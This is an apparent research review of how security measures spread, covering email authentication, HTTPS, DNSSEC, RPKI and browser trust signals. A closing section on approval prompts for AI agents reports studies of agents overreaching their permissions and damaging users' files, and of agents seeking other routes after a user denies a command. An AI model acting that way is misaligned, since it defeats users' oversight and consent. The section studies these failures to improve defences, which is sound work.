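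Other governments' experience points the same way. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) reports DMARC adoption above 99% on UK government domains, where the authorities combined a mandate with a free service that monitors each domain's email settings. Chile has no mandate, and a vendor's 2024 estimate put adoption among its government domains at around 12%. Mellafe warns that the countries count different kinds of domain, and these are rates of publication, not enforcement. Still, the British service is a sensible answer to Kamath's complaint because it does work that small operators have no time for.

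Google's rules help it work out who is responsible for bulk mail. A "p=none" policy is enough for that because Google itself requires alignment for mail sent directly to personal accounts, whatever policy the domain owner publishes. Forwarded and mailing-list messages are exempt from this requirement.

The penalties reflect this purpose. Mail that fails SPF, DKIM or the alignment test may be refused or sent to spam. If a sender has no DMARC record, Google's main penalty is to withhold help with delivery problems, though its list of error codes also includes one for temporarily slowing the sender's mail. Google began with temporary errors and planned to start refusing non-compliant mail in April 2024, according to *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT. Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025.

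Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* gives Google's figures for the results. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders began to follow good security practice. Google had already started to require some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022, and Kumaran credited that rule with a 75% fall. If both percentages use the same measure, about 9% of the original volume remained after the two changes.

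These figures count mail that lacked authentication, so they don't show how many forgeries DMARC policies stopped. Google also lowers them by refusing mail, even if the senders fixed nothing.

The effect on publishing is easier to see. Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Berezin slightly overstates the case in arguing that the rules raised publication without moving owners to enforce. According to EasyDMARC's *2025 DMARC Adoption Report*, the number of top domains with DMARC grew by 75% between 2023 and 2025 (64% on the figures in the company's later report), while the number with enforcing policies grew by 50%. More owners were enforcing, but their share of all publishers fell by roughly a tenth.

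DMARC adoption rose steadily from 55.6% to 58.4% in the eight-month study by Länge and colleagues, with no jump when Microsoft's rule came into force partway through. Many bulk senders had presumably met Google's and Yahoo's requirements the year before, so they didn't need to change anything to comply with Microsoft's.

### Mail providers hold back too

Even a "reject" policy blocks forged mail only if the receiving service applies it. Hu and Wang tested this between December 2017 and January 2018 by sending forged messages to their own accounts at 35 popular email services. The messages appeared to come from 30 domains, of which ten had no authentication records, ten had SPF or DKIM but no strict policy, and ten had a "reject" policy. Hu and Wang varied the content and the type of sending address and repeated each combination five times, for 1,500 messages to each service and 52,500 in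 all.

At 34 of the 35 services, at least one forgery reached the inbox. Hotmail was the exception, but it still delivered a forgery, with a warning, when the false sender was one of the victim's existing contacts. The share of forgeries that reached the inbox fell as the forged domain's policy got stricter, from 60.5% for domains with no records to 47.3% for those with a relaxed policy and 28.4% for those with "reject".

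The results behind these averages differed sharply between services. Gmail delivered to the inbox 93% of forgeries from domains without records, 66% from domains with a relaxed policy, and none from domains with "reject". Yahoo and iCloud also kept out every forgery from the "reject" group. Moving to "reject" therefore gave domain owners much more protection against forgeries sent to these services.

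Sixteen of the 35 services looked up DMARC policies, but six of them still delivered some forgeries they should have refused. Fastmail put 64% of them in the inbox. Another 15 services checked SPF or DKIM without looking up the DMARC policy, and four checked nothing. Hu and Wang concluded that providers tend to put delivery ahead of security. They sent few messages, most of them harmless, which may have made them easier to deliver than a real phishing campaign. They also used only ten domains for each type of policy.

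Providers have some of the same reasons for caution as domain owners. A user who misses a genuine message will blame the mail service, and one of the nine administrators said it can be easier to fetch a message from the spam folder than to get its sender to fix an SPF record. The federal directive did not require agencies to check their incoming mail, though DHS strongly recommended it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 35-service test in the same form, but the largest providers do more now. Google says it generally handles failing mail according to the domain owner's policy. *Split Alignment* (Hamza, Jonker and colleagues, October 2026) presented a repeatable test of how receivers apply DMARC. The test exposed serious faults in the checks at four major email services, several of which had fixed them by publication.

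Stricter checking has also blocked legitimate mail. Hager and Petrlic (2026) found that receivers sometimes refuse mail that passes every rule, because the DNS lookups behind the checks fail. A sender can therefore lose messages despite configuring everything correctly.

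## Why did encrypted websites become the norm while other certificate schemes stalled?

A domain owner who tightens an email policy risks losing genuine mail, and the protection mostly helps outsiders. Website owners had similarly weak incentives to adopt certificates in 2015. A certificate usually cost money, often took more than an hour to install and drove visitors away if the owner forgot to renew it. Yet browsers now load nearly every public page over HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. Among other efforts to secure parts of the internet with signatures, Certificate Transparency has become close to universal and RPKI is spreading quickly, but DNSSEC has spread slowly since the 1990s and browsers have withdrawn public key pinning.

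### How a site gets a certificate, and how a browser checks it

The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group runs Let's Encrypt, a certification authority that has offered free certificates to the public since December 2015. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, describe how software on a site's server obtains a certificate without human help:

1. The software creates a key pair for its account and sends the authority the public key.
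2. It orders a certificate for, say, example.com.
3. The authority replies with a random token.
4. The software puts a file containing the token in the site's "/.well-known/acme-challenge/" folder.
5. The authority fetches the file, which shows that the applicant controls the site.
6. The software sends a signing request with the public key that the site will use.
7. The authority submits a draft certificate to public logs, collects their signed receipts, then signs the final certificate and sends it back.

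An owner can instead prove control by adding the token to the domain's DNS records. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, 86% of successful proofs used the file and 13% used DNS records.

Browsers check a website's certificate without the visitor doing anything. When a browser connects, the server sends its certificate, and the browser checks the domain name, the expiry date and the issuing authority's signature. It follows the signatures up to a root certificate on a list that the browser or operating system maintains. The server also signs data from the current connection with its private key, so a thief who copies only the certificate can't use it. If a check fails, the browser normally shows a full-page warning.

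### From under a third of page loads to nearly all

Browser makers measure HTTPS adoption by page loads, while researchers who scan lists of domains measure it by sites. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) uses both measures. For later years, *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports Firefox data, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports Chrome data.

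| Date | Population | Share using or supporting HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Firefox page loads | under 30% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
| 2015 | Chrome page loads | 30–45%, depending on platform | Thompson and colleagues |
| September 2015 | About 141,000 sites that stayed in the Alexa top million until 2019 | 56% | Aas and colleagues |
| April 2016 | Alexa top million sites | 30% | Felt and colleagues |
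| February 2017 | Alexa top million sites | 40% | Felt and colleagues |
| January 2019 | The same 141,000 sites | 86% | Aas and colleagues |
| About 2020 | Chrome page loads | 95–99% on most platforms | Thompson and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | Firefox page loads | 92% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Chrome page loads from public sites | 97% to over 99% | Thompson and colleagues |

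Popular sites switched first. In February 2017, 87% of the top 100 sites supported HTTPS, compared with 51% of the top 100,000 and 40% of the top million. Only 10% of the top million used it by default, redirecting visitors who arrived over HTTP. Like domains with a "p=none" email policy, the other sites that supported HTTPS had done the technical work but left most visitors unprotected.

Small differences between the page-load figures mean little. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who each open the same nine HTTP pages from a Google search. One opens each result in a new tab, and 10% of their page loads use HTTPS. The other goes back to Google after each result, and the share is 50%. The Firefox figures for 2014 and 2025 also come from different counting methods, and the older method gives lower results.

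Most of the remaining unencrypted page loads are hard to encrypt. In early 2025, 5.5% of Firefox page loads went to local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. No public authority can certify these, because the same address exists on millions of home networks. Excluding them, about 97% of Firefox page loads were encrypted, close to Chrome's share. Encryption is much less common in poorer countries, averaging 72% across ten of the least developed and 51% in Sudan.

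### What made site owners switch

Search ranking is the weakest of the usual explanations for the spread of HTTPS. Google began to favour HTTPS sites in August 2014 but called this "a very lightweight signal". Twenty months later, only 5% of the top million sites used HTTPS by default.

Browser makers also restricted some features to HTTPS pages. In April 2016 Chrome stopped giving HTTP pages a visitor's location, and it did not let those pages use Service Workers, scripts that allow a site to work offline. Felt and colleagues credit such features, together with public demand, for the switch among top sites. They did not measure the effect separately, but the explanation is plausible for a newspaper or a shop with its own engineers. A small business site, such as a plumber's, had no use for either feature.

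The evidence for warnings is stronger. In January 2017 Chrome began marking HTTP pages that collect passwords or card numbers as "not secure", a change the Chromium Blog (2016) had announced the previous September. Google was already tracking 100 popular non-Google sites. The number using HTTPS by default rose from 24 in February 2016 to 44 in February 2017, and Google's *Say "yes" to HTTPS* reported 71 that October. If the list stayed the same, the pace doubled from under two sites a month to more than three. Some of those sites must have begun the work before the warnings appeared, so the warnings don't explain the whole increase.

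Let's Encrypt greatly increased the number of secure sites but had little effect on the number of secure page loads. By January 2019 it had more valid certificates than all other authorities combined, and its certificates covered 58% of the domain names that answered over HTTPS. But they secured only 3.6% of the full connection set-ups in the test version of Firefox, because the busiest sites bought certificates elsewhere.

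Let's Encrypt explains only part of the move to HTTPS, even among fairly popular sites. In the group of 141,000 long-lived sites, the number without HTTPS fell by 41,780 between September 2015 and January 2019. By then 30,229 of the group used Let's Encrypt, so it can account for at most 72% of the change. The true share is probably much lower, because in another count of long-lived popular sites using Let's Encrypt, Aas and colleagues found that 75% had previously had a certificate from another authority.

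Many small sites adopted encryption through their hosting companies. About 200 of these companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, so many site owners got certificates without having to decide anything. Roughly half of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates got them through a plugin for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies give their customers.

Hosting companies could do this because the certificates were free. The cheapest of the five largest authorities charged $69 a year in 2015, so a company with a million customers would have paid $69 million a year at list price. But free certificates had not been enough on their own. StartCom, another authority, had offered them for non-commercial sites since 2011. According to Aas and colleagues, Let's Encrypt was the first to combine free certificates with full automation.

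Felt and colleagues predicted in 2017 that widespread adoption of encryption among less popular sites would take five more years unless a tool or hosting service produced a breakthrough. Automatic certificates from hosting companies look very much like that breakthrough.

Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users for permission before opening a public site over HTTP, its strongest HTTP warning so far. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that the old "Not secure" label appeared only after the user's data was already exposed, and that people often missed it. When HTTP was common, the label was the strongest warning Chrome could give without spoiling browsing.

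Chrome's new prompt interrupts few people. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early Google data in which nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Chrome also doesn't ask again about an HTTP site that the user visits at least every two weeks.

Few users would have chosen this protection on their own. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that about two million Firefox users had ever turned on a similar optional setting, and about a third of them turned it off. Their one-month sample included more than 140 million Firefox users.

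### Where administrators failed

Under the old procedure, setting up HTTPS was hard even for people with relevant knowledge. For the lab study in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017) asked 28 such people to set it up on Apache, a common web server program. Only four earned an A for their configuration on a standard online test, and two had no valid configuration when time ran out. The researchers also interviewed seven experienced security auditors, whose accounts of real companies supported the lab results.

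Participants struggled to find reliable instructions. They then had to create a signing request, edit several configuration files and choose cipher suites, the sets of algorithms that encrypt a connection. Krombholz and colleagues found that worries about compatibility drove many of the participants' choices, because stricter settings can shut out visitors with old browsers. The email administrators had a similar fear of losing genuine mail.

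Lab participants have less time and less at stake than administrators of live sites, so the study may overstate the failure rate. But scans of real servers also found many errors. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site. Owners also let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse before renewing them.

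Certbot, a program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, automates most of this work for people who run their own servers. With Let's Encrypt it removed or reduced each of the main sources of error:

| Step | The problem for administrators | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and buy a certificate | Confusing products, and an average price of $178 a year at the five largest authorities | Requests a free certificate |
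| Request it and prove control of the domain | Obscure commands that many people copied from a tutorial | Writes the request and answers the authority's challenge |
| Install it | Several configuration files | Edits the files, tests them and reverses the change if a test fails |
| Choose security settings | Difficult trade-offs between security and compatibility | Applies recommended settings and can update them |
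| Renew it | A manual job every year or so, easy to forget | Requests a new certificate before the old one expires |

Let's Encrypt certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal by making it tedious to do manually. Only 2.9% of renewals came after the old certificate expired. Among top-million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, 2.2% were serving an expired one, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

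These comparisons could overstate the software's benefits, since the people who choose it may be more careful. *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by having 31 participants set up HTTPS both ways in a lab. The automated method improved both ease of use and security.

Automation can also repeat one mistake on a large scale. In early 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén found that, at many shared hosting companies, an attacker could pass one of Let's Encrypt's automatic tests and obtain a certificate for another customer's domain. Let's Encrypt disabled the test immediately and later replaced it.

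### Certificate Transparency and key pinning

Browsers trust many authorities, and most of them can issue a certificate for any domain. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created a false certificate for Google's domains. In *Mission Accomplished?*, Amann, Gasser and colleagues (2017) measured several defences that engineers introduced after such break-ins.

With public key pinning, a site sent the browser a list of acceptable keys, and the browser refused any other key for that site until the list expired. This would block false certificates from careless authorities. But a site that lost its keys would lock out returning visitors, and an attacker who briefly controlled a site could pin their own key and lock out the real owner. Felt and colleagues found pinning on 0.4% of the top million sites in April 2016 and 0.5% ten months later. Chrome removed pinning in 2019, and Firefox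 did in 2020.

Certificate Transparency puts the work on the authorities instead. Before they issue a certificate, they submit it to public logs that nobody can edit unnoticed. The logs return signed receipts, which the browser checks. Authorities can still issue a false certificate, but the domain's owner can find it in the logs and complain.

In 2017, Amann and colleagues found logging receipts for about 7 million domains, but judged that pinning was rare and often misconfigured. Chrome then required certificates issued after April 2018 to be logged before it would trust them, and Apple introduced a similar rule that year. A certificate authority that skipped the logs would have sold certificates that produced error pages. Logging became normal for public websites, and most site owners did not have to do anything.

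Browsers can impose other conditions in the same way. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. The change is part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Sites have just over three months to replace certificates that depend on such a key before Chrome users see a full-page warning.

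### DNSSEC

DNS answers originally carried no signatures, so an attacker who could tamper with a lookup could send a visitor to the wrong server. With DNSSEC, a domain's owner signs the domain's records and passes a digest of the public key to the registry that runs the parent domain, such as .com. The registry signs that digest, and the chain of signatures continues up to a single root key. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can check the whole chain.

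Engineers published the first version of DNSSEC in 1997 and signed the DNS root in 2010. By 2024, owners had signed only about 4% of .com domains, while APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, estimated that resolvers checked signatures for roughly a third of internet users.

A site owner who adopts DNSSEC takes on a risk for a benefit that visitors can't see. If the signatures break, resolvers that check them return no address, and their users can't reach the site. When the messaging company Slack tried to introduce DNSSEC in 2021 and then reversed the change, some customers could not reach it for about a day. Most websites also already have HTTPS, which makes a false address much less useful to an attacker because the wrong server can't normally present a valid certificate.

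DNSSEC might have offered more if browsers had accepted DANE, a 2012 standard that lets owners publish their website keys in signed DNS records. Aas and colleagues found almost no servers using it and no major browser supporting it. Neither browser makers nor server operators had much reason to adopt it before the other did. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by persuading IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, to vouch for its certificates, so nearly every existing browser accepted them from the start.

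DNSSEC can be widely adopted. More than half of .nl domains use it, after SIDN, the Dutch registry, began to reward registrars for signing domains, as it also rewards them for adopting DMARC. Registrars signed domains for their customers, much as hosting companies set up certificates for theirs.

### RPKI

The networks that make up the internet announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach, and for decades neighbouring networks accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan's national telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread abroad, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

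RPKI, a public-key infrastructure for internet routing, lets the holder of an address block sign a statement naming the network that may announce it. The five regional registries that allocate addresses manage the certificates, and most holders can create a statement through a registry's website. A network that checks the statements drops any announcement that contradicts one. It still accepts announcements for blocks that have no statement, so operators could start checking before most holders had signed.

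NIST's public monitor showed signed statements for about a fifth of IPv4 routes in 2020 and more than half in May 2024. Large carriers drove much of this growth. AT&T began to drop announcements from its peers that contradicted signed statements in 2019, and several other international carriers did the same over the next two years. In 2020, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, launched a public page naming networks that did not filter. Once the big carriers filtered, an address holder who signed got protection across much of the internet without persuading anyone else.

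RPKI checks only the network where a route originates, so an attacker can still pretend to be a stop on the way to that network. Mistakes and break-ins can also disrupt service. In January 2024 an intruder got into Orange Spain's registry account, which had a weak password, and published false statements that led other networks to drop many of the company's routes for several hours.

### Which differences the outcomes track

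The table compares the schemes on the points that seem to matter most.

| Scheme | Who does the publisher's work | Who can refuse | What a mistake by the publisher can cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Hosting companies and automatic software, for many sites | Browsers | Warnings to visitors | Nearly all public page loads |
| Certificate Transparency | Certification authorities | Browsers | Rejected certificates | Standard for public websites |
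| Key pinning | Each site | Browsers, but only for sites that opted in | Lasting lockout of returning visitors | Withdrawn |
| DNSSEC | Usually the owner and the registrar | Resolvers | The domain disappears for some users | Low in .com, high where registries pay |
| RPKI | Address holders, through registry websites | Large carriers | Loss of connectivity | More than half of IPv4 routes by 2024 |

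In the successful schemes, a few parties did most of the work, and early adopters gained some benefit before everyone else joined. Gatekeepers, meaning intermediaries that much traffic must pass through and that can refuse it, then checked for compliance and refused those who broke the rules. The danger of an outage probably contributed to the failure of key pinning, but it does not explain the results alone, because RPKI carries a similar danger and has spread anyway. The quality of the cryptography does not explain them either, since it is sound in all five schemes.

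Five schemes are too few to separate these causes cleanly, especially since the causes tend to occur together. The .nl domains come closest to a controlled comparison. They use the same DNSSEC standard as .com and run the same risk of outages, but SIDN pays intermediaries to do the work, and adoption is more than ten times higher.

Gatekeepers also had to time their enforcement. Chrome could require transparency logs when few domains had receipts, because a small number of certificate authorities could fix the problem for everyone. Blocking HTTP in 2015 would have broken most of the web for Chrome's users, so Chrome began with mild labels and waited until few people would see the stronger warning.

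## Do people notice trust signals and act on them?

Browsers show a full-page warning when a site's certificate has expired, even to visitors who don't know what a certificate is. Other trust signals work only if a person notices a name or an icon, understands it and changes their behavior because of it. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested whether people do this, with mostly discouraging results. AI agents raise the same problem, because many of them ask users to approve an action by clicking a button.

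### Signing and encrypting by hand

PGP lets people sign and encrypt email with keys they manage themselves. The sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and the recipient opens it with the matching private key. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave 12 experienced email users 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message to the members of an imaginary political campaign. Four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so the recipients could not open it. Participants had less trouble with signing, but Whitten and Tygar could not tell whether anyone noticed the result when PGP checked the signature on a reply.

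Whitten and Tygar concluded that security software needs its own kind of interface design, so in their view better screens could solve the problem. According to Sheng and colleagues (2006), who tested a later version of PGP, the researcher Simson Garfinkel instead blamed PGP's method of certifying keys. In his view, somebody other than the user has to look after the keys.

A later experiment supports Garfinkel. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to ordinary webmail. They asked 20 students, in pairs of friends, to exchange tax details by encrypted email. Only one pair succeeded, which took 45 minutes, and no other pair had a member who had studied public-key cryptography. Seven pairs encrypted a message with the sender's own key, the same mistake that seven people had made in 1999. One participant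 emailed his private key and its password to his friend. Another said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

The sample was small and young, but students who use webmail every day are unlikely to be worse at this than most people. The screens had changed a great deal in sixteen years, but users still had to create, exchange and choose between keys.

### Signing without keeping a key

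Software developers increasingly use signing tools that leave them with no long-term key to lose. With identity-based signing, a developer logs in through an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub. A service then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the account to a temporary key, and the tool signs the software with that key.

*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) covers about 3,900 problem reports and requests that users of five identity-based signing systems posted on GitHub between November 2021 and November 2025. Two analysts developed a classification from a sample of 100, and a language model applied it to the wider collection. The model labelled 2,965 reports (76%) as involving a usability problem. On 80 reports held back for testing, it agreed closely with the analysts about which ones involved such a problem.

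Many of the complaints were about command-line tools, signature checking, and the settings that control whose signatures to accept. One user's check failed with a generic error, and only the debugging output showed that the certificate named a different identity from the one in the user's policy. Another user could not sign in because the computer's clock was three minutes off.

Kalu and colleagues conclude that these tools move the burden from keys to configuration and checking. Complaints are concentrated in configuration and checking, but this is only indirect evidence of a shift, because the researchers did not count complaints about older tools in the same way. Nearly half of the usability reports (1,401) came from HashiCorp Vault, which does signing but also stores passwords and other secrets. Reports fell over time for five of the eight components the researchers tracked and rose for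 one. The declines could mean that the software became easier to use or that fewer users bothered to report problems.

Website certificates avoided much of this problem because browser makers set the rules for everyone, although administrators had struggled to install certificates by hand. A company that checks signed software has to write its own lists of acceptable signers, and it can make a mistake in any of them.

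### A warning on a forged email

Email services that deliver a suspicious message can add a warning and let the reader decide. Hu and Wang tested this on 488 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They presented the study as a survey of email habits and paid everyone at the end of it. Ten days later they sent a forged message that seemed to come from Mechanical Turk's technical support, with a link to a harmless page. For half of the recruits, the message included a written warning.

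| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 243 | 245 |
| Received the forgery with working tracking | 176 | 179 |
| Opened it | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked the link | 46 | 32 |
| Clicks as a share of those who opened it | 48.9% | 37.2% |

The warning may have helped, but the experiment was too small to show it. If warnings made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from slightly below zero to 26 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or none. The evidence is firmer that many people click despite the warning, since more than a third of those who opened the message with the warning did so.

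Hu and Wang tested only one message and one style of warning, and clicking does not mean that a user's password was stolen. Most people at the time would have seen no warning. Only nine of the 35 email services they examined displayed any, and four did so consistently in their mobile apps. Some services made forgeries more convincing. When the false sender was one of the user's contacts, 25 services added details such as the contact's photo or earlier messages. The Czech service Seznam put a green tick and the words "trusted address" beside a forged sender.

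Refusing to deliver the message works better than any of these labels because users don't have to judge it. Gmail did this when the imitated domain had a "reject" policy.

### The company name in the address bar

Browsers used to display a company's legal name beside the web address if its website had an extended-validation (EV) certificate. The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019) explains that these certificates, introduced in 2007, require the certification authority to confirm that the applicant is a genuine legal entity. A customer who knew to look for their bank's name could, in principle, spot a copy of the site that lacked it.

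Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether customers would. They hid the name from 1% of people using Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers. The table gives some results for sites with EV certificates in January 2019.

| What users did | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
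| Submitted a form, as a share of page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved card | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Opened the panel with details about the site | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the use of the details panel clearly changed, and Thompson and colleagues suggest that the large label may have attracted accidental clicks. When they looked separately at the 20 most visited EV sites and corrected for the number of comparisons, one site had fewer visits from people who could not see the name.

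The experiment used real sites at their real addresses, so it imitated a perfect copy of a site with the same address. It can't show whether a missing name would have alarmed someone who already found the address odd. The researchers worked for Google, which was deciding whether to keep the display, but the two groups behaved so similarly that bias in interpreting the results could hardly matter.

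People also paid little attention to trust signals in surveys that showed them login pages. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a login page for PayPal or HSBC, in some cases with the wrong country code beside the company's name. No more than 8% in any group mentioned the code as strange. In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at the address accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the website, 85% said Google and 13% gave the right answer. The survey tested seven ways of displaying the address, some of which emphasised the true domain, but they made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. Nobody had to type a real password, so people may have been less careful than usual.

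Even customers who read the company name in the address bar could not rely on it. The finance site mint.com displayed the name of its parent company, "Intuit Inc.", and a researcher obtained a valid certificate for "Stripe, Inc." by registering a company with that name in a different US state from the payments firm. In August 2019, *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced that Chrome would move the company name from the address bar to the details panel, which hardly anyone opens.

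### The padlock

The padlock beside a web address meant that the connection was encrypted and the certificate matched the domain. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what they thought it meant. Only 11% chose just the correct meaning. Another 59% also chose meanings it did not have, such as that the site was safe, and 30% did not recognize that it indicated an encrypted connection.

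These users did react to the icon, though. The researchers, who also worked at Google, showed everyone a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Of those who saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53% of those who saw a settings icon instead and 50% of those who saw no icon. In the group with no icon, only 17% of those who remarked on its absence said they would continue, compared with 61% of the others.

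This survey is the best evidence here that people don't ignore small security icons. It probably exaggerates how often they look at them, because it asked them to judge an online shop's security. A bigger problem is that their reaction rests on the false belief that a padlock means a shop is honest. A criminal can get a certificate for a fake shop as easily as an honest trader can for a real one. Among people who mentioned the padlock, those who misunderstood it were more likely to call the shop trustworthy (88%) than those who understood it (75%).

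Once nearly every site had a padlock, the icon did not help people tell good sites from bad ones. In May 2023 the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace it. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that a settings icon would take its place on desktop and Android that September. Google's post noted that the FBI and other organisations had been telling people that the lock did not mean a site was safe.

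### What software can decide, and what it can't

Signals have generally worked better when software acted on them than when people had to interpret them. Gmail protected users who had never heard of DMARC by refusing messages, while email warnings, company names and padlocks relied on people noticing and understanding them, which most did not.

Some warnings work. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier research in which better wording and design led fewer people to click past certificate warnings. They recommend interrupting users when something looks wrong rather than relying on quiet signs that all is well. When a certificate warning appears, software has already checked the certificate and stopped the page. The user only decides whether to override the warning, and stays safe by doing nothing.

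Software also makes mistakes, as when mail servers reject genuine messages because a DNS lookup failed. More importantly, it can check only what somebody has specified precisely. Mail from a lookalike domain passes the email checks because they don't test whether the domain is the one the reader expected. Thompson and colleagues suggest that browsers could compare addresses with those of popular sites and interrupt the user when one looks suspiciously similar. Software would then make part of that judgement too, though it would raise some false alarms.

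### Approval prompts for AI agents

An agent's approval prompt requires more judgement than a padlock did, because the user has to decide whether a particular step serves the task, often while doing something else. Earlier research gives little reason to expect careful decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, and people habitually accepted consent requests that looked like familiar boilerplate. Agent prompts are also harder to judge because they show only one step, and a harmless-looking step may complete a harmful sequence.

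Many permission prompts contain very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed the designs in use and found that most prompts in released products show a raw command on one line. Some ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

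The same paper examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to judge the command, and some reports involved both faults. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often careless approval does harm.

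There are few good measurements of how often people approve prompts without reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared two kinds of prompt with 16 participants and asked in a questionnaire how often they read the details and how often they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the interruptions. But people who click by habit can't reliably report how often they do it. Click records show how often people approve, but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to get on with the work, and so is weak evidence that users trust the agent.

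An August 2026 experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closer to measuring the harm. Some participants wrote standing rules that could let an action run automatically or make the agent ask first. These rules stopped less overreach than ordinary human-in-the-loop prompts did. Agents working under the rules carried out 148 actions that overreached. Users had approved 133 of them (90%) when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically.

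Participants with rules saw fewer prompts for overreaching actions, but fewer interruptions did not by themselves make people more careful. This may be partly because they saw prompts only for actions they had earlier marked "ask", which they may already have been inclined to allow. The experiment didn't record whether they read what they approved, but an "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when the user wants the task finished.

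The obvious remedy is to let software decide routine cases and prompt the user only about the rest. In May 2026 the review of approval designs found that screening actions by risk was the only approach that promised both few interruptions and strong security, and that no released product used it. By October, *Let the Agent Do It?* described permission systems that increasingly use the user's instructions to decide whether to allow an action. It also noted that Anthropic had introduced an automatic mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, partly to reduce approval fatigue.

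The evidence from email and the web suggests which decisions to move from people to software. Software can enforce a spending limit of £90, a list of permitted shops or a ban on deleting files, because it can check each of these definitively without relying on anybody's attention. The customer has to judge whether these are the shoes they wanted, and a prompt that shows the shoes, the price and the seller gives them a fair chance of doing so, unlike one that reads "submit_form #checkout".

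*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that after a user denies a command, an agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. That is useful if the user objected only to the command, for instance because it would have read a private file. But if the user objected to the goal itself, such as a purchase, the software also has to block other ways of reaching it.

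## When does a plain, unsigned flag work?

Moving a decision from people to software helps only if whoever runs the software wants to follow the rule. Flags are a good way to study this because nothing in their design forces anyone to comply. Website owners use robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and ads.txt to name the companies that may sell their advertising space. Browsers can send sites a one-line privacy request, either the older Do Not Track or the newer Global Privacy Control. All of these are easy to publish and easy to ignore, but the companies that receive them have responded very differently.

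### Robots.txt and the search engines

Early web crawlers sometimes overwhelmed small sites, and in 1994 engineers proposed robots.txt as a way to give them instructions. The IETF made it a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. An owner puts a text file at the top level of the site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Allow: /account/help/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

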